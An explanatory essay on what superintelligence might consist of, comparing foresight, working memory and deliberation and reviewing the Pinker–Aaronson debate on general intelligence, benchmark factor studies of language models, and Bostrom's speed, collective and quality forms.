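# What Superintelligence Could Consist Of: Foresight, Working Memory and Deliberation Beyond Human Limits

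## What superintelligence means and what it might be made of

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far more capable than humans across virtually all cognitive domains. Most people who use the word mean a future AI system a stage beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Much of the writing on the subject is about when superintelligence might arrive and whether anyone could control it, and less is about what it would consist of. If one mind is much better than another, it ought to have more of something. Three plausible candidates are the ability to see further ahead, to hold more considerations in mind at once, and to deliberate for longer.

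### How people have defined it

The statistician I. J. Good gave superintelligence its first standard definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good was most interested in the activity of designing machines. Because this is intellectual work, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

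The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since offered several definitions. His 1997 version, quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence* page, describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The version most people now cite, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". This is wider than Good's definition in one way, since an enhanced human brain would also count. It is also loose, and the computer scientist Wilks (2019), who thought Bostrom had declared AI dangerous without looking closely at how it works, noted that Bostrom concedes that a similar wording is vague.

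Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, has also had trouble defining superintelligence. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he admitted that every definition he had come up with had significant problems. The following year, he and thirteen other researchers proposed another in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines AGI as roughly matching a single median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence (ASI) as outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually all of them.

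They also specify the size of the group, which makes their standard the most concrete so far. The group consists of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Twenty thousand such people would put in 200,000 person-years, about the effort of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. A superintelligence would have to reliably outperform this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time, on nearly any problem, whether in battery chemistry or contract law.

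Setting the date at 2010 keeps the standard from shifting as better tools make people more capable. Without a fixed date, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large group of humans can add nothing to its performance. They dropped this definition partly because it might be far harder to meet, and partly because it makes it easy to forget that somebody still has to use the system to produce things humans find worthwhile.

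There is a wide gap between their AGI and their superintelligence, and a system at expert level in every field, but no higher, would fall in it. Narrow systems count as neither. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does this better than any human can, and AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, but neither can do anything else.

### Achievements and abilities

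All of these definitions are about results, so someone could apply any of them by watching what a system gets done, without knowing how it does it. That is useful for some purposes, but it means that two systems could both qualify as superintelligent while working in very different ways.

A superintelligence could be a million copies of a roughly human-level system that run fast and divide the work between them, or a single system that takes in the whole problem by itself. *From AGI to ASI* defines superintelligence broadly enough to include both. It suggests that a superintelligence might be a collective of millions of instances, and it sets the bar high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from groups. The two forms would probably fail in different ways. The collective might overlook a connection between two facts because no single copy had considered both, as happens between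 government departments. The single system would be less prone to that, but a mistaken assumption could run through all its work with no other system to catch it.

Legg argued in the podcast that people who do not know where an AI system is strong and where it is fragile will misjudge both its uses and its risks. He also argued that the strengths and weaknesses of a future superintelligence are an open question. It might be far better than humans at some things and hardly better at others.

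Some researchers have begun to describe intelligence in terms of abilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses "more intelligent than humans" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and explicitly excludes broader meanings such as "solving problems" or "achieving objectives". Carlsmith considers the worry that this definition combines many different things, and replies that houses also differ in many ways, yet a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. Some critics find that reply too quick and doubt that intelligence is a single thing in which AI could exceed humans. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that researchers already have a framework for AGI that assesses AI systems across ten cognitive domains.

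The nearest equivalent for superintelligence is a table in which Genewein and colleagues list the advantages of digital minds over biological ones. The table includes working memory, internal processing speed, perfect copying and the direct sharing of experience. It omits foresight, presumably because hardware alone doesn't provide it. Digital minds would have to gain more foresight through the other advantages or through better methods.

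### Three candidates

Take a finance minister whose country has fixed its currency to the dollar. The central bank is running out of dollars to defend the rate. She has until about the end of the month to decide whether to devalue, let the currency float, or replace it with a new one.

*Foresight* is the ability to predict and plan usefully into the future. The minister has to predict how high inflation will be in a year if the currency floats. She also has to plan, which involves her own later choices and other people's responses to them, and a good forecaster could still be poor at this. If she announces the reform on a Friday, depositors may be queuing outside the banks on Monday. She could close the banks for a week, but then importers could not pay for fuel, and she needs to know before Friday what she would do about that.

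*Working memory* is the information a mind can keep active and relate together at one moment, as distinct from what it has stored. The minister has everything she needs in her files and has read most of it, but she also has to see how the facts affect each other. A devaluation helps exporters but ruins firms that borrowed in dollars. Their failure damages the banks that lent to them, which may force the treasury into a rescue it can only pay for by printing money, and that brings back the inflation the reform was supposed to end. She may know each link and still miss the loop if she no longer has the exporters in mind when she gets to the treasury. In today's AI systems, the closest counterpart is the context window, the amount of text a language model can take into account when producing its next output. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Legg called it "more like working memory", in contrast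 to the longer-lasting memory for events that the models lacked.

*Deliberation* is a connected series of reasoning steps in which later steps use, check and revise earlier ones. Over three weeks the minister might work out what a float would do to wages, notice that the answer depends on how the unions read the announcement, find that her figure for union contracts is two years old, and redo the first step. Lying awake over the same worry for three weeks would not be deliberation, because her later thoughts would not build on or correct her earlier ones.

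Foresight, working memory and deliberation support each other. A plan with many branches is hard to keep in mind without working memory, and patient deliberation on paper can make up for some of what working memory loses. A better mind could have other strengths too. Bostrom's 1997 definition includes creativity and social skill, and a minister who could persuade the unions might need less of the other abilities.

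### Three questions to ask of each

*Would running a human mind faster already provide it?* If so, the ability is just a result of speed. Good drew a similar distinction in the 1960s, giving machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination. Bostrom later made the distinction explicit by dividing superintelligence into speed (a human-like mind run faster), collective (many minds combined) and quality (a mind that thinks better). If the minister could fit a hundred hours of thought into one night, she would certainly deliberate for longer, but it is much less obvious that she could keep more facts in mind at once. Working memory therefore looks like a better candidate than deliberation for an ability that speed does not provide. However, Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book,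 groups memory capacity with processing power and suggests that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter more than either.

*Do humans with notes, computers and colleagues already have it?* People who reform a currency rely on colleagues and written records. The same essay by Bostrom lists notepads, spreadsheets and visualisation software as aids that raise a person's effective intelligence, and peer review and scientific journals as aids that raise a society's. A sceptical forum post states its conclusion in its title, *the super is in the equipment not the intelligence*. If that is right, an AI system with a huge working memory may have little that a well-run ministry lacks. Carlsmith thinks equipment helps only up to a point, because human groups remain constrained by their members' brains. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) points out one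 such constraint, which is that brains have no direct interface for copying information from one to another. An adviser who has spent a year studying the banks' accounts can pass on to the minister only what fits into a briefing. For each ability, the open question is whether the aids extend it or only substitute for it until the problem becomes too complicated.

Superintelligence has to show up in virtually all domains, so an ability would be a poor candidate for what it consists of if having more of that ability helped in only a handful of them. AlphaGo could look further ahead than its opponents, but it was no use for anything except Go. Some tasks also leave no room for improvement. A bright child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence could play it better. Legg suspects that computational complexity may leave some much more serious tasks in a similar position,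 with machines not much better than people.

### Why the human level need not be a ceiling

These questions matter only if minds can be much better than human ones. Carlsmith holds that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", mainly because the brain is physically constrained. It has about a hundred billion neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second and send signals at no more than some hundreds of metres a second. It runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Carlsmith adds that ability varies among people and among species, and that machines have already passed humans at particular tasks, none of which one would expect if the human level were a natural stopping point.

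The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses nearly 20% of its oxygen, according to Szegedi, Douida and colleagues in *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (2026). *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that a brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons. The body cannot reduce the brain's energy supply during a famine, which presumably limits how large a brain a species can sustain, according to *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*.

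Researchers disagree about what stopped the human brain from growing further. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, attributes this limit to the birth canal, since a wider one would interfere with walking upright. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, considers the pelvis an unlikely limit. According to analyses Hofman cites, heat and energy supply alone would not stop growth until the brain was at least ten times its present size.

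Hofman's own answer is wiring. If every unit in a network connects to every other, then U units need U(U − 1) connections, so ten units need 90 and a hundred need 9,900. Real brains need less wiring because they link most parts only to their neighbours, but its share of the space still rises as brains grow. It fills 6% of the neocortex (the brain's folded outer part) in a hedgehog and more than 40% in a human. Signals also take longer to travel along longer connections. *Biology, geometry and information* describes a trade-off in which thicker connections carry signals faster but fewer of them fit into the same space. In Hofman's model, processing capacity peaks at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present size, and a still larger brain would work less efficiently. Another model that Hofman cites leaves less room for improvement, because the best size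 is about twice today's volume and the present brain performs only 20–30% below the optimum.

This is evidence of a ceiling on human brains, since evolution could not have made people very much cleverer by giving them bigger heads. The ceiling comes from slow signals and bulky cables, which are far smaller problems for machines. In the podcast, Legg compares the brain's 20 watts with a data centre's 200 megawatts, and the brain's signals, which travel at about 30 metres a second, with signals at the speed of light. He puts the machine ahead by a factor of a million or more on each of energy, size, signalling frequency and signalling speed.

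A signal that travels ten million times faster does not bring ten million times the foresight. Genewein and colleagues, who are not sceptics, point out that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every domain that isn't a toy, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from cleverer ways of searching. Some human strengths may also exist *because* of human limits. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* traces cumulative culture to the difficulty of passing knowledge from one person to another, and expects that machines able to copy their states directly might never develop the mechanisms behind it. Genewein and colleagues report a similar argument that people have to compress the world into concepts because so little information can get in or out of a brain at once, and that a machine with a wider channel may not need to. They think it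 is unclear whether training on human writing avoids this problem.

Facts about neurons cannot settle how far intelligence could rise above the human level. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) accepts that we have no reason to suppose human intelligence is close to the limit, but replies that we have equally little reason to suppose the limit is far beyond it. The distance to the limit may well differ between foresight, working memory and deliberation, since a forecast can fail because the world is unpredictable, however good the brain or machine that made it.

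## Whether intelligence is one thing that can be exceeded

Asking how far machines could exceed human intelligence assumes that intelligence is something a mind can have more of. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts this. In 2022 he debated the question with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI, in two posts on Aaronson's blog. In the first, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless. This is surprising at first, because he also defends IQ tests and the "general factor" behind them.

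### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than most to be good at arithmetic and at repeating strings of digits. Spearman proposed that a single quantity underlies this pattern. Psychologists call it the general factor of intelligence, or *g*.

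Researchers calculate g, the general factor of intelligence, by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation among people as possible. If ten tests had nothing in common, this sum would capture only about a tenth of the variation. If every pair of K tests correlates at r (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), the share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K, so ten tests that correlate at 0.4 give 46%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual share for real people at 40–60%.

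The general factor (*g*) predicts school results and job performance. Few psychologists dispute the correlations, but they disagree about the cause. It could be one property of the brain, such as the speed of its signals. But the same correlations would appear if each test drew on an overlapping sample of many small processes, or if different abilities strengthened one another during childhood. In either case, *g* would be a statistical summary of a person's abilities rather than a part of the mind.

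### Pinker's argument

The writer Sarah Constantin thought that Pinker's defence of *g* sat badly with his view of superintelligence. If *g* is real enough to correlate with the thickness of the brain's cortex, why should it stop making sense beyond the highest score any human has reached? Aaronson passed the question on and published the answer in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*

Pinker points out that *g* was designed only to measure differences among humans, within the narrow range they occupy. He thinks it makes no sense to ask for AlphaGo's IQ.

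He adds that *g* doesn't describe a mechanism. In the earlier post he compared it to horsepower, which is a good measure but doesn't explain how cars move. Here he compares it to the overall rating a consumer magazine gives a car. Cars with powerful engines often have better suspension and sound systems too, so a single rating is informative, but an engineer can't use it to build an engine.

Pinker concludes that extrapolating *g* is a fantasy. He compares this to athletic ability. Good swimmers also tend to be better than average at fencing and shooting, but that doesn't mean sports science is on its way to producing a superathlete. We can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and we would recognise Superman if we met him, but no single physiology produces all of these abilities, and larger doses of steroids won't lead to one. Different machines will fly and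 see X-rays, using different technologies.

Pinker's best example is digit recall, which is part of many IQ tests. A few lines of code could beat any human at it decades ago, and old-fashioned programs also did better than people at vocabulary and analogy questions. He writes that if superintelligence consisted of very high IQ scores, it would have been here since the 1970s, and none of those programs helped cure cancer.

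This is a strong reason to doubt that a test can measure a machine's intelligence. We can learn something about a person from digit recall because, in people, it correlates with many other abilities, but a program written to recall digits has none of them. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a better working memory would matter, because the program only stores the digits, and the finance minister's difficulty was in relating facts to one another.

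### Aaronson's replies

Aaronson objects to Pinker's description of superintelligence as incoherent. He calls something coherent if we could recognise it if we saw it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this sense, although physics rules it out, but a square circle is not. Since Pinker concedes that we might recognise a superintelligence, Aaronson thinks they can only be arguing about whether one is physically possible.

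He also gives a description to recognise it by. The mathematician John von Neumann was far above the average person in understanding and insight, and a superintelligence would be as far above von Neumann. Aaronson sees no reason why that should be impossible, given how tightly evolution constrained the human brain. (His other example, an Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster, is about speed.)

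The description indicates what is meant, but it assumes a scale on which one can measure the step from an average person to von Neumann and then add another step of the same size. Pinker denies that such a scale exists. He had already complained about treating intelligence as "whatever Einstein has more of than we do", and remarked that Einstein's advice on world politics was nothing special.

In the comments, Aaronson quotes Pinker's restatement that superintelligence corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world, and replies with the example of the computer. A nineteenth-century sceptic could reasonably have asked why one device should play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums, as if a single superpower enabled them all. One device can do all three because they all turned out to be computation. A sceptic's failure to see a common mechanism is therefore weak evidence that there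 isn't one, though this example doesn't show that there is one for intelligence.

Pinker thought driving showed how hard even one human task is. In 2022 he expected self-driving cars that surpass humans to be years if not decades away. By November 2026, according to *Fortune*, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Pinker seems to have been too pessimistic about the timing, but Waymo's cars are consistent with his other point, that success at driving comes from engineering aimed at driving.

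The blogger Scott Alexander's reply, in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), treats concepts as bundles of useful correlations, and so does not depend on a hidden mechanism. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning he would beat her at weights, wrestling and anything else of that kind. There may be no answer to whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. "Strength" is still a useful word, but it would stop being useful if people's arm strength had nothing to do with their grip strength. Verbal and math scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, about as strongly as the grip strength of a person's two hands, at 0.76.

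Alexander also turns the horsepower comparison around. He writes that for years AI researchers mocked the idea of putting a lump of "intelligence" into a machine without first understanding language or vision. OpenAI then built larger networks, trained them on more text, and got better results on tasks of all kinds. Pinker could answer that these networks have a particular design and training data, the sort of mechanism he wants people to study. But Alexander has made the dispute easier to settle, because researchers can check whether abilities go together in machines.

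### Many dimensions and many environments

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further than Pinker and maintains that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could, though its mind is weak in other ways.

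Having many dimensions doesn't by itself rule out superintelligence. If a system were better than people on every dimension that matters, there would be no need to combine the dimensions into one score, and the usual definition only requires it to be better in virtually all domains. Kelly's argument therefore also depends on his claim that every design involves trade-offs and no mind can do everything well. But trade-offs apply to designs with the same resources, so a general AI system might be worse than specialised programs at every task and still be better than humans at all of them. Similarly, a smartphone takes worse pictures than the best dedicated camera of its year but outperforms the camera, calculator and telephone of 1985.

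In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), the AI researcher who created the ARC family of reasoning tests, compares *g* to physical fitness. Results for running, swimming and sit-ups would correlate, and we could calculate a general factor of fitness, but a very fit person would still die on the surface of Venus. He thinks human intellect is also specialised for its surroundings. Intelligence tests don't reveal this because they contain only tasks that humans can do.

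Chollet writes that humans are bad at planning more than a few years ahead and at problems that need a large working memory, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, among other examples. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He writes that systems with a broader scope than ours, or with more power to generalise within our scope, would have intelligence beyond that of humans, but he rejects an absolute scale that covers every possible task.

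Critics of the idea of general intelligence often cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) points out that the real world contains only a small and orderly part of those problems. Suppose we have to predict the tosses of a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is right only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, so its estimate approaches the true bias of any coin as the tosses accumulate. After four heads and no tails, it still gives tails one chance in six. Because the rule uses only the counts of heads and tails, it can't detect a repeating sequence of heads, tails, tails, which a person would soon notice.

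Each predictor in this series is more general than the one before, and we can see this without averaging over all conceivable worlds. The example is convenient, though, because each predictor can do nearly everything the previous one can, whereas a human can't do everything a squirrel can.

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, James Fodor (2018) argues that Bostrom's book never analyses intelligence and shifts between three meanings of it: the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at prediction and planning. Fodor thinks this spoils the argument for an intelligence explosion. Like Good, Bostrom counts designing AI among the human skills that a superintelligence would exceed, but he then expects its intelligence to grow exponentially, as if it were a single number. If intelligence is a mixture of skills, there may be no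 such number to grow. A commenter replied that an AI could improve several skills at once. That is true, but someone would then have to show that gains in one skill speed up gains in the others.

### Whether naming the abilities helps

Foresight, working memory and deliberation avoid some of these objections because none of them depends on *g* or on IQ tests. We can measure each one separately. Foresight, for instance, can be measured by how far ahead a system's forecasts remain better than guesses based on past frequencies. Pinker himself defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, and doing that in a complicated environment seems to require both predicting and relating one fact to another.

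However, naming a capacity does not explain how it works. Pinker's list of what researchers should study includes things like search and pattern-matching, and "foresight" is closer to "horsepower" than to either of those. Each of the three capacities may also be a bundle of separate skills. Skill at predicting next week's weather might have little to do with skill at predicting how a trade union will react to a devaluation, and then we would have to ask whether *foresight* is one thing, just as we do with *intelligence*. Fodor would add that prediction and planning are a small part of what people do. He doubts that a machine with only those abilities could handle language or persuade anyone.

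Weighting the abilities is also a problem. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) imagine a formula that rates a system's general intelligence at 3.56, and point out that an equally plausible formula would give a very different number. Combining foresight, working memory and deliberation into one score would require deciding how much foresight makes up for poor deliberation. The weights stop mattering only if a system is ahead on all three.

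Naming foresight, working memory and deliberation replaces one vague claim about superintelligence with three that people can test. Each claim needs evidence that the ability carries over from one kind of task to another. Pinker and Kelly are right to demand this evidence, since AlphaGo's foresight was no help outside Go.

### Do scores rise together in AI models?

"Intelligence" is a useful word for machines, by Alexander's standard, if machines that are better at one thing are usually better at others, and mostly they are. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that one factor accounts for 66% of the variation in test scores among language models, against 40–50% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks (standard tests for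 AI). Krakauer gets 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and science. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks, and 0.68 when the benchmarks were from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text instead of a single one. The *ADELE technical blog* cites these conflicting results as an example of what happens when tests are not diverse enough. Ilić and Gignac had a similar worry and declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence", because true general intelligence should also show up in tests of spatial ability.

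Differences in release date also inflate these figures. A model from 2025 will beat a model from 2019 at almost anything, so a study that covers many years will find that scores rise together. Krakauer corrected for this by predicting each model's score from its release date and analysing only how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. The single factor then accounted for 77% instead of 90%. Every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively, so a model that is better at mathematics than its release date predicts is usually better at programming too.

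The same study finds that the factor has weakened. Its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months. Krakauer attributes this to the companies all building larger models in much the same way at first, and then beginning to specialise. Each group had only seven models, so this is at most weak evidence of a decline.

Krakauer also reports what look like Kelly's trade-offs. After removing the general factor, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24. But most of this negative correlation is a product of the arithmetic. Once a model's overall level is subtracted from its five scores, the remainders must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. With five similar benchmarks, that alone gives an average correlation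 of about −0.25. The more informative result is that competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

None of this explains why scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves the whole model. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of the abilities and developers pay for the work on each. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds.

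In the contingent world, abilities go together because developers work on each of them, just as an expensive car in Pinker's example has a good engine and a good sound system because the manufacturer paid for both. Epoch AI finds a little evidence for this. In its data, one dimension captures about half the variation, and a weaker second one distinguishes models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Nearly all the models that fit this pattern most strongly were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic had been concentrating on coding agents. Superintelligence would still be possible in such a world, but developers would have to improve each ability separately, and a gain in foresight might not improve deliberation.

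### The uneven profile of AI in late 2026

Two recent tests show how uneven current systems are. ARC-AGI-3, the latest in Chollet's series, measures how well a system copes with something new. It puts the player into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When it came out in March 2026, humans could solve all of the games and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

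The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI system completes real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Pinker and Kelly could point out that a model that does well on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar still does worse than a professional at most ordinary jobs. Astra gained 30 points from a different setup, which also fits Chollet's view that ability depends on the environment. Krakauer would probably object to the standard setup instead, since he compares testing an AI model without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down.

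The other side can point out that AI systems went from nearly hopeless to fairly good at both puzzle games and freelance work within about a year, although the two have little in common on the surface. Claude Fable 5.2 was also ahead of OpenAI's models in both comparisons, although the one on freelance work involves the older Astra. We would expect these results if a general ability exists, but also if both companies were working hard on everything.

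The percentages don't measure the unevenness. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, someone who gets six questions out of ten right isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. The comparison with humans also depends on which humans we choose. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI system competes with a different specialist on each project, and few individuals could match the specialists on four projects in ten. Claude Fable 5.2 may therefore be below the human level when compared with a whole profession but above it when compared with an individual.

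Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this mixture to last. They call AI a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some ways but prone to failures that few people would make, and they think such a system is much likelier than one that outperforms us at virtually everything. They argue that an odd failure doesn't disprove a machine's general ability, just as an optical illusion doesn't disprove ours. Their prediction is plausible as long as machines and brains work so differently, but no particular gap deserves much weight, since the one on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost total to small or nothing in eight months. New gaps will keep appearing in the news whatever happens because, as Epoch AI suspects, benchmarks tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them.

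## Thinking faster, thinking in numbers and thinking better

A system may score higher on a test because it thinks faster, because more copies of it are working together, or because each copy thinks better, and the score alone doesn't show which. Bostrom divides superintelligence into three matching types: speed, collective and quality.

### Bostrom's three forms

In his 2014 book, Bostrom defines a *speed superintelligence* as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter.

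"Faster" and "more" are easy to define here, but "smarter" is much harder. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he explains it by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals, and with the difference between people who have a particular mental capacity and people who lack it.

The argument that machines could think faster than people rests on hardware. Bostrom estimates that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times the rate. Nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second at most, and light travels more than two million times faster. If a human-like mind ran a million times faster than a brain, it would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours. However, the hardware ratio doesn't measure how much faster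 a machine would think, because one processor cycle does far less than one neuron, and a program that imitates a brain may need a great many cycles for every firing.

Bostrom thinks the forms would differ in what they could do directly, which he calls their "direct reach". A collective would do best at work that can be split into parts, and a speed superintelligence at work with many steps that must be done in sequence. A quality superintelligence could also solve problems that neither of the others could solve in practice. Their "indirect reach" would be the same, because any of them could in time build the others. This measure is generous, since humans already have the same indirect reach if they can build a superintelligence at all. It also applies only to minds capable enough to start that work.

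### A fast dog and a fast Einstein

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He thought a mind far beyond ours would have to be more than a faster human mind, just as a human is more than a faster dog. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

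A mind that runs *k* times faster does in T/*k* years what it would otherwise do in T years. It reaches the same ideas sooner, and more of them before a deadline, but no value of *k* lets it reach an idea it would never have reached at its original speed.

The assumption that a dog would never get to algebra rests on intuition, since nobody has watched a dog think for a thousand years. The world's hundreds of millions of dogs together live roughly a thousand dog-years every minute, and none has shown any sign of algebra. But those are separate short lives, and dogs pass on very little of what they learn. A person who grew up without language might not get to algebra in a thousand years either, so some of the gap between dogs and humans comes from culture. Culture doesn't explain the whole gap, because dogs that grow up in human families still don't learn algebra.

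In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) makes the same comparison. He writes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are more intelligent than worms, though he admits that we can't pinpoint why. The comparison with dogs is good evidence that minds differ in more than speed, but it doesn't show that there is a similar step above humans.

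Aaronson asks us to imagine an AI system that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later, since it would get through the ten years between the two theories in less than four days. After a year it would have had all the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak.

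Aaronson chose speed because he didn't want to assume anything that might be impossible. If thinking is a kind of computation, a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, then run the simulation faster. An AI better than Einstein at finding theories would have been a more direct example, but a sceptic could deny that one is possible.

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He also imagined an AI version of the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who once proposed that the United States threaten to bomb the Soviet Union unless it submitted to a world government. This AI would come up with the same proposal in nanoseconds, but the speed would not make it better advice.

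Pinker also objects that a thousandfold faster search would hardly matter, because the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If a theory takes *n* bits to write down, there are 2ⁿ candidates of that length. A thousand is about 2¹⁰, so in the same time the faster searcher can cover theories that are ten bits longer, which is little more than one extra letter of text.

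This would be decisive if scientists searched by trying every theory in turn. Aaronson answers that his AI doesn't, because it has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before it is sped up. He is right, but this means that the impressive part of the example is Einstein's talent, which the example multiplies by a thousand without explaining.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, illustrated this in the comments by imagining the same speedup for a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected special relativity, atomic theory, the kinetic theory of heat and Darwinian evolution. Davis expects that this man, thinking a thousand times faster, would have produced thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthroughs. Yet he might have scored as well as Einstein on an IQ test. Davis concludes that whatever made Einstein exceptional has little to do with speed. He accepts that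 a sped-up Einstein would have finished his great papers of 1905 in a day and general relativity within a week, but doubts we can be confident about how much more he would have achieved.

Davis made his scientist stubborn. A real scientist might have come to believe in atoms after seeing enough experiments or working through the arguments properly. But the example still shows that having time to think is different from using it well.

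Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, points out that special relativity rests on Newtonian mechanics and on classical electromagnetism, which he dates to 1862. A superintelligence could therefore have discovered special relativity 43 years before Einstein did, and general relativity 53 years early if it had also developed the necessary geometry itself. This suggests that thinking was a bottleneck for decades, though that is easier to say now that we know which of the many puzzles in the physics of 1862 were worth pursuing.

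### Einstein's later years

Matt von Hippel, a theoretical physicist, looked for evidence in Einstein's life. In *Einstein-Years*, he writes that we can't examine a thousand years of Einstein's thought, but we can examine the 76 years he lived. In that time Einstein wrote the 1905 papers, developed general relativity, and later raised some challenges that deepened the understanding of quantum mechanics. He then worked for decades on a unified theory of physics and, as far as von Hippel knows, made no useful progress. Von Hippel has never seen anyone cite the work from this period.

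Von Hippel thinks people overstate how much old age explains Einstein's lack of later success, so an AI Einstein that stayed at his peak might not avoid the problem. Von Hippel attributes Einstein's success to a background, temperament and interests that suited the problems of the time, and especially to his willingness to take other people's mathematics seriously as physics. His successes then led him to pursue a theory that wasn't going to work. Von Hippel suspects that even the greatest physicist, given a thousand years, would run out of problems that suited them.

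We can't infer from this one life what Einstein would have done with another nine centuries. He might have given up on the unified theory after the first century. But his life is the only direct evidence anyone in the debate offers, and it goes against the assumption that a genius keeps producing at the same rate.

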